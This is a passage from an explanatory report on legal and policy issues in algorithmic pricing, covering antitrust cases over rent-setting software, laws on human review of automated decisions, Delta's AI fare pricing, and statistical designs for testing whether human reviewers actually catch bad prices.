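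The enforcers add that competitors can reach an agreement without speaking to each other. One party can propose a joint plan, and the others can accept it by their conduct, for example by signing up with the same software company. The idea comes from *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which a Texas cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had discussed it. A software vendor could similarly invite landlords into a joint plan by telling each one that its competitors would also share their data and follow the recommended prices. If the vendor only promised better forecasts, the evidence of an agreement would be much weaker, since a landlord would have a reason to buy the software whatever its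 competitors did.

The starting-price argument is a strong answer to a firm that says it often charged something else, but it only works if there was an agreement. The Ninth Circuit made this distinction in the Las Vegas case. The Plymouth dealers had agreed to use their list, whereas the hotel guests had dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed to use Cendyn's prices. RealPage's low acceptance rate makes it harder to infer that landlords agreed to follow the software, but it would not excuse them if emails or testimony showed that they had agreed to start from its recommendations.

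### The landlord cases

Trial judges have disagreed about how much a landlord's freedom to refuse a recommended price should matter. In the renters' litigation against RealPage in Tennessee, the judge let claims continue but declined to apply the per se rule, which left the renters with more to prove. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal Judge in Washington Applies Per Se Treatment for Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims*, one reason was that the renters had not alleged that RealPage or any landlord "can enforce acceptance of price recommendations". The judge was also reluctant to presume harm from a new business practice that economists had not studied enough.

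Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle explicitly disagreed. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) reports that in December 2024 he held that the renters in *Duffy v. Yardi* had described a per se violation. As he read the allegations, Yardi invited landlords to trade confidential information for higher rents, and they accepted by using the product.

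The judges' disagreement is about what kind of agreement the renters described. If landlords agreed only to receive advice, their freedom to reject it is a good reason for a court to examine the agreement's effects before condemning it. If they agreed to use the advice to raise rents together, a lack of enforcement shouldn't protect them from liability, because many ordinary cartels have no way to punish members who cheat.

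Confidential data may matter more than the power to override. Holland & Knight (2024) saw an emerging consensus that claims can avoid early dismissal if users knowingly contribute sensitive information that the software uses to set prices for everyone. A landlord who rejects every recommendation for a year has still supplied a year of data for its competitors' recommendations. The Third Circuit notes that exchanging information is not illegal per se but can help show that competitors had a price agreement.

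Yardi won another case on the question of data. In *Mach v. Yardi*, renters sued under California's antitrust law over Yardi's Revenue IQ program, formerly called RENTmaximizer. In October 2025 a state judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute to settle. Inside Class Actions describes it as the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach that stage, and says Yardi's early evidence was critical. Yardi (2025) says the ruling confirmed that the program does not use any client's confidential pricing information to recommend prices, and by its design cannot. Yardi is describing its own victory, but a court can check this claim by examining the software, which is much easier than checking whether a manager felt free to refuse a price.

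That ruling did not end *Duffy*. In March 2026 the court dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because it lacked jurisdiction over them, a decision unrelated to how they set rents (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026). Yardi also asked for an early ruling in its favor, which the renters opposed (Law360, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*). On 13 October the judge largely denied that request and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords (Riley, *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*, 2026). By 1 December the renters had added more landlords to the case (Beck, *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). The October decision allows more fact-finding, so Yardi could still win on the same ground as in California.

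Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reports that a federal judge in New Jersey let the state's claims proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords because the state alleged that all but one landlord had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. On this approach, a formal right to reject a price is a weak defense for a landlord who has stopped using it. In September, the judge let the state renew its claims against one landlord, AvalonBay, according to Monterose (2026), in *NJ Can Renew RealPage Antitrust Claims Against REIT*.

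In Tennessee, renters asked a court in October 2026 to let them sue as a class over RealPage's software (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*). Many landlords have paid to leave the case, and later that month, on 16 October, a judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). These settlements don't show whether the defence would have worked, since a landlord may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

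### What Greystar allegedly told a competitor

The strongest evidence of an agreement may be communication between competitors rather than acceptance rates. In its case against RealPage and several landlords, the Department of Justice alleges that Greystar gave its auto-accept settings to a competitor, Willow Bridge.

Those settings would be useful to a competitor. Suppose Willow Bridge learns that Greystar automatically accepts any rise of up to 4% a day. When Willow Bridge's software recommends a 3% rise, it can guess that Greystar's nearby buildings may have received similar recommendations, and that a rise of that size would go through there without a manager's review. Willow Bridge can then raise its own rent with less risk of losing tenants. Greystar could still refuse any price, but Willow Bridge would know roughly when it was likely to do so. A landlord deciding independently has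 little reason to give this information away. But one exchange of settings doesn't prove an agreement on rents, and the allegation remains unproven.

Greystar agreed to settle with the Department in August 2025, on proposed terms that do not depend on how often its managers refuse a recommendation. Greystar may not use software that draws on competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and it may not share such data with competitors. It may not attend meetings of competing landlords hosted by RealPage, and it must cooperate with the government's case against RealPage. If it uses another company's pricing software that has not been certified as meeting the terms, it must accept a monitor. The federal settlement involved no payment, but Greystar separately agreed to pay $7 million to a group of states and $50 million to renters.

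The Department later proposed similar terms for Willow Bridge. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, these also bar software that Willow Bridge owns from using nonpublic data from other companies or even from another Willow Bridge property. The law firm adds that the Department does not think it needs evidence of a backroom deal or direct communication between competitors. If that is right, the exchange with Greystar would strengthen the case but would not be essential to it. No court has accepted the Department's view after a trial.

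The states that sued alongside the Department are also continuing their case against RealPage. On 1 October 2026, a federal court in North Carolina declined to treat the federal settlement as a reason to dismiss their claims, according to *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026). LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, has settled with a group of states for $7 million and agreed to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents, according to *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Oregon Business Report, 2026).

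### Do non-binding recommendations raise prices?

Laboratory experiments suggest that recommendations can push prices up or down when sellers have made no agreement. In the game run by Normann and colleagues, sellers who could override a collusive algorithm ended up charging less than sellers without one.

In the "Outsourcing" treatment, people could hand over all their pricing to the algorithm, but those who did could not override it until the game ended. People used the algorithm less often in this treatment than in the "Recommendation" treatment, where they could override it. Prices in both treatments were lower than without an algorithm. The freedom to refuse therefore made people more willing to use the algorithm, but it was not the only thing that kept prices down. Collusion also requires the other seller's cooperation, and in many pairs that seller had not handed over its pricing.

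In *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion* (2023), Matthias Hunold and Tobias Werner compared two recommendation policies in a laboratory market. Sellers took account of both, though they were free to ignore them. One algorithm responded only mildly when a seller undercut the others, and prices fell. The other recommended a strategy that sellers would have had no reason to abandon if everyone followed it. It produced a wider range of results, some of them more collusive. The effect of a recommendation depended on how the algorithm responded to sellers who refused it. Sellers could refuse under both policies, so a court could not have distinguished the two from that fact alone.

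These results partly support the Tennessee judge's caution. Courts apply the per se rule to practices that almost always harm competition, and shared recommendations don't seem to do that when sellers act separately. But the results are no defense for firms that agreed to follow recommendations, because the sellers in the laboratory had no such agreement. The experiments also lasted a few hours, whereas landlords can use the same software for years. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates for real apartments suggest higher rents.

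### State laws and voluntary acceptance

California and New York have passed laws that deal with shared pricing software directly, and they treat a freely accepted price very differently.

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person to adopt its recommended price. The coercion ban requires no agreement among competitors, but it doesn't apply when a landlord accepts a recommendation voluntarily.

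Much will depend on what counts as coercion, which the law doesn't define. A vendor that threatened to cut off customers who refused its prices would presumably be coercing them. The answer is less clear for RealPage, which allegedly made property managers write a reason for each refusal and took disputes to their bosses, and for Cendyn, which allegedly scored hotels. Such practices make refusal unpleasant but not impossible. If courts read "coercion" narrowly, vendors could continue to use a good deal of pressure.

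The same law makes the independence defence less useful at the start of a case, because plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. A landlord can still argue at trial that it made its own decisions. The law's definition is also not limited to confidential data, so a vendor might need more than the argument that succeeded in *Mach* to defeat a claim under the new provisions.

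New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It covers software that collects rent figures or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. The law treats a landlord who sets rents based on those recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard, as having made an unlawful agreement. Voluntary acceptance is therefore no defence, because the law prohibits the acceptance itself.

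Overriding the recommendation might not be a defence either. A manager who saw a recommendation of $1,540 and charged $1,515 could still have based that rent on the recommendation. To be safe, she would have to ignore the software, and then her employer would have little reason to pay for it. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts speech, including advice based on public information.

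New Jersey followed in 2026 with the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act, which together regulate rent-setting algorithms and surveillance pricing, according to Crowell & Moring.

New York's rule is easier to enforce than California's ban on coercion because enforcers don't have to find out why a manager accepted a price. But because the rule ignores those reasons, it may also stop landlords from following recommendations to lower rents. Users of the software seem to have followed such recommendations in the 2008–2010 recession.

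## What makes human review meaningful, and how can it be tested?

Human review of a price is meaningful if the reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation and stop it from taking effect. A firm can test this by slipping a dozen wrong prices into a reviewer's queue and counting how many she stops. The main laws on human involvement in automated decisions mostly describe what a reviewer should know and be allowed to do. They don't require this kind of test, and they cover few ordinary prices.

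### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Exceptions include decisions the person has consented to, but she can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

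In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm each of the computer's refusals. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted the factors, and said that its clients made the lending decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as applying even if bank employees took part, because they nearly always followed the score.

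That finding measures how often lenders agreed with the score, not how often the score changed their decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 940 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed only 30 decisions. Acceptance rates for price recommendations likewise include cases where the person would have chosen the same price without the recommendation. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. A lender with evidence that the score changed few of its decisions might therefore get a different result.

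The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling of the person, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises firms to watch for later legislation that defines it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, says that review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely, meaningful and competent. The Act also relaxes the limits on fully automated decisions, so firms have less reason to pretend that a person decided.

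California's definition is more specific. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes it, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the software counts as automated decision-making technology. According to Baker McKenzie, businesses that use this technology for significant decisions must tell people and let them opt out from 1 January 2027.

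An earlier draft from California's privacy agency, the CPPA, also covered software that substantially facilitates human decisions, but the final rules cover only software that replaces human decisions, as Freshfields explains. A lender whose staff properly review every score and agree with 99% of them could therefore fall outside California's rules, while the same score might count as an automated decision in the EU.

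Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

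| Rule | Credit | Housing | Prices | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Refusing a loan | Probably refusing a tenant | Only prices based on personal data, with a serious effect | May 2018 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Refusing a loan | Probably refusing a tenant | As under the GDPR | By February 2026 for most main data provisions |
| California | Granting or refusing a loan, with exemptions | Granting or refusing housing | Not prices as such | January 2027 |
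| AI Act, Article 14 | Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Not private renting | Life and health insurance only | December 2027 |

The UK date comes from a guide for Northern Irish businesses to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. EU regulators' guidelines treat a price's effect as serious when, for example, the price is so high that it effectively shuts someone out, according to IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*.

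Most prices fall far short of that. If a landlord offers a one-bedroom apartment to every applicant at $1,540, the rent isn't a decision about a particular person, and none of these four laws requires anyone to review it. Refusing an applicant because of an automated screening score is different because it is a decision about that person. EU consumer law requires sellers to tell buyers when software has personalised a price, but not how it did so, according to Inside Privacy. Antitrust law can apply to shared rent-setting software, but that depends on whether competitors made an agreement.

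### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to do things they mostly can't do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can justify buying the software because an official will check its output, and the vendor can blame the official when the software fails, but neither has to show that the official catches errors.

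California's rules could similarly encourage businesses to appoint a reviewer whether or not she improves any decisions, because a firm with a qualifying reviewer doesn't have to notify people or let them opt out.

The best reply to Green is that people do some parts of the job well, and that removing the reviewer doesn't remove the flawed software. At Zalando, blocking the managers' most promising overrides cut profit on those products by about a third. A reviewer who misses most errors can still correct one that an applicant points out. If a lender uses a score based on somebody else's debt, the applicant needs a person who will read her evidence and can change the result. A law that simply dropped human review could leave her with the same score and nobody who can correct it.

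This is a good argument against abolishing human review, but Green doesn't propose that. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned oversight works, and then to let the public examine both. The argument doesn't answer that demand, and firms could meet much of it by testing their reviewers.

Green's argument is about governments. A retailer has more reason than a government does to find its own mistakes, because bad prices lose it money, except when a price is bad only for the customer.

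### What Delta would have to disclose

In 2025, Delta Air Lines gave a public assurance that people oversaw the price recommendations it was testing from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. Delta's president had said the software covered about 3% of the airline's domestic business, with a goal of 20% by the end of the year, as quoted in One Mile at a Time's *Delta Using AI For Pricing Tickets, To Manipulate Market, Increase Profits*. Three senators asked whether Delta was using personal data to set individual prices. Delta (2025) denied this in its reply and described the software as a tool for its analysts, "who oversee and fine-tune the recommendations".

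The letter also says Delta has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. Suppose the software priced 600,000 of them, which is 3% of 20 million. If an analyst spent ten seconds on each, checking them all once would take about 1,670 hours, or a full day's work for 208 people. Delta's analysts could instead rely on exception-based review, but most fares would then take effect without anyone seeing them.

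Fetcherr's *Dynamic Pricing in Aviation* (2024) says that an airline's staff can act on the software's suggestions themselves or automate the process. It adds that the software can change prices within set boundaries "without human intervention when confidence levels are high", and that staff can override it. In *Uri Yerushalmi of Fetcherr on how its AI tools suggest fares*, an interview with Silk, the company's chief AI officer said that the model could "make actual decisions" and that airlines could restrict the prices it considered. These statements describe the product rather than Delta's settings, so they don't contradict Delta's letter.

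For *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025), Fortune asked whether Delta's safeguards were human or automated and got no immediate answer. In a November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), 24 members of the House of Representatives asked whether Delta accepted Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether it had automated any of this, and whether its analysts' jobs had changed. They also asked what the 20% was a percentage of, since it could refer to fares, routes or tickets sold. Most of the public argument has been about personal data. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists open questions about Delta's pricing, but none is about what the analysts do.

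To let outsiders check its claim, Delta would have to disclose:

1. The share of fares that an analyst approves before publication, the share that stands unless an analyst objects, and the share that software publishes within limits.
2. Who sets those limits, how wide they are, and how many fares they send to a person.
3. How many analysts review fares, how many fares each one sees in a day, and how long each review takes.
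4. How often analysts change a recommendation, in which direction, and by how much.
5. Who can reverse an analyst's decision, how often that happens, and which results affect her pay.
6. How many known errors analysts catch when someone tests them.

Delta could publish most of this as totals without revealing its prices on any route. But if, as Delta says, its pricing uses no personal data, nobody can use the privacy laws on automated decisions to demand the figures. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims by most American companies, but it has no such authority over airlines. *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026) points out that the Department of Transportation has that authority instead.

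### Five conditions for stopping a bad price

The conditions for meaningful review follow from what must happen before a person can stop a bad price. Suppose the software recommends $1,900 for a $1,500 apartment because its records list two bedrooms instead of one.

| Condition | What the property manager needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to look at this rent properly | Timed reviews |
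| Information | The number of bedrooms, in a place where she will see it | Planted errors |
| Independent basis for judgement | Her own idea of what a one-bedroom apartment is worth | Prices set before she sees the recommendation |
| Incentive | No penalty for objecting when she is right | Records of what happens to people who refuse |
| Authority | A refusal that stands | Records of who was overruled |

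The software's price goes through if any one of these is missing. The chance that she stops it is:

chance she looks × chance she sees the facts × chance she recognises the error × chance she objects × chance her objection stands

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well. If each is 90%, she stops about 59% of bad prices. If managers above her reverse nine out of ten of her objections, the last chance falls to 10% and she stops only about 6.6%. Even training that taught her to recognise every error would then raise that figure only to about 7.3%.

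The laws cover only some of these conditions. California requires reviewers to have authority and relevant information, and the AI Act also requires training and awareness of automation bias. Neither sets a minimum time for review or clearly protects a reviewer's pay when she refuses a recommendation. None of the four laws sets the share of bad decisions a reviewer has to catch.

### How many errors to plant

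In a planted-error test, someone changes a few recommendations before the reviewer sees them and blocks the altered prices from reaching customers. The errors should resemble those the software could make, such as a missing bedroom or a trade fair in the wrong month. Some should be obvious and others hard to spot.

The number of planted errors a test needs depends on what miss rate the firm will accept. Suppose a firm accepts a reviewer who misses 10% of errors and wants to detect one who misses half. With five planted errors, the poor reviewer would catch all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But the acceptable reviewer would miss at least one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so it would be unfair to fail anyone who missed one.

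Twelve errors are enough if a reviewer fails when she misses four or more. For someone who misses a share m of errors, the chance of missing exactly k out of 12 is:

C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from 12. Adding the results for zero, one, two and three misses gives the chance of passing. For the reviewer who misses half, this is:

(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) ÷ 2¹² = 299 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 7.3%

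The test therefore detects the poor reviewer about 93% of the time. By the same calculation, it wrongly fails the good reviewer 2.6% of the time. Twelve is the smallest number that keeps the detection rate at 90% or higher and the rate of wrongful failures below 5%.

Smaller differences need much larger tests. To detect a reviewer who misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, with the same two limits, the firm would need about:

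(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 1.282 × √(0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 101 planted errors

Each reviewer needs to be tested on twelve errors of her own. If a firm spread twelve errors over six reviewers and they missed half, it couldn't tell whether all six were mediocre or three were excellent and three never looked. The calculation also assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely, so the errors should be of different kinds and fall on different days.

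People seem to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test that plants too many would make reviewers look better than they are. Planting fewer makes the test take longer. If one price in 100 is a planted error, a reviewer has to check 1,200 prices to see twelve errors. That would take four days for someone who reviews 300 prices a day, but 100 days for a property manager who reviews one price a day for each of twelve floor plans.

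The firm also has to count how many good prices she refuses, because a reviewer could catch all twelve errors by refusing every price, and that review would be useless.

### Testing the other conditions

To test whether reviewers have enough time, a firm can ask a few experienced managers to check some prices carefully and record how long they take. If a careful check takes 90 seconds and a reviewer gets 200 prices a day, she needs five hours. If her other duties leave her one hour, she can't be reviewing most of them properly. Logs of how long each price stayed on her screen are weaker evidence, since she may have been on the phone. A better test is to halve the workload of randomly chosen reviewers for a month. If they then catch more planted errors, lack of time was part of the problem.

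A firm can see who actually decides a price if it records every version, from the recommendation to the reviewer's figure and any later change, with the name of whoever made it. At Zillow, a record that stopped at the analyst's valuation would have missed the amount that the system allegedly added afterwards. Reversing a reviewer's decision isn't always bad, since a regional manager may know better, and a complete absence of reversals may only mean that reviewers have stopped objecting. The firm should therefore count how many recommendations reviewers refused as well as how many of those refusals stood.

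Planted errors also let a firm test incentives, because refusing one is always correct. The firm can check how reviewers who refused were treated before they or their bosses learned of the test. If they had to write an explanation, take a call from the vendor and answer to a regional manager, while colleagues who approved the same kind of error heard nothing, the firm is discouraging correct refusals. It should also compare the two groups' pay and appraisals over a longer period, because a written policy that welcomes disagreement doesn't show how reviewers who disagree are treated.

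To test whether a reviewer has an independent basis for her prices, the firm can hide a small random share of recommendations until she has entered her own price. How far she then moves toward the recommendation measures the weight she gives the software, and her first prices show whether she has anything to add. Suppose the software prices an apartment $100 too high one week and $100 too low the next. If her first prices are wrong in the same direction by about the same amount, she is probably reasoning from the same data or has learned to imitate the software. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, her judgement can help even if she is no more accurate. To test separately whether her overrides earn more, the firm can randomly block some of them.

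### Costs and cheating

The tests take little of a reviewer's time. Reviewing twelve planted errors at 90 seconds each takes 18 minutes. If she also sets her own price before seeing the algorithm's for 5% of 1,200 prices, at three minutes each, that adds three hours. Someone also has to invent realistic errors, keep the records and analyse them. This is a small task for a firm with thousands of prices, but it may not be worth it for a hotel with 50 rooms.

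A planted error does more serious harm if it gets past review and reaches a customer. If a tenant signs a lease at a rent the landlord deliberately set too high, the landlord has harmed her for the sake of a test. The system should block altered prices automatically, so that her protection doesn't depend on the reviewer being tested. Secret tests can also damage trust. Reviewers who expect punishment for a miss may start rejecting unusual prices, even good ones. The firm could tell staff that it runs these tests but not when, and use early results to fix workloads before it judges anyone.

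A firm could inflate its score by planting an obvious error, such as a rent of $15 instead of $1,500, warning the staff, testing only its best reviewers, or running the test five times and publishing the best result. Vendors could also cheat if their software can recognise the altered prices and flag them. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, the dates and the reviewers, and the firm should commit in advance to publishing every result along with a description of the errors. Some of the errors could be copies of real ones that the firm discovered too late, which would make it harder to argue that they were unrealistic.

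Reviewers can cheat too, for example by leaving each price open for 90 seconds while they do something else, or by changing every recommendation by a dollar so that the records show many overrides. Neither trick would help them find a planted error, so a firm that runs the tests together is harder to fool than one that relies on timing or override counts alone.
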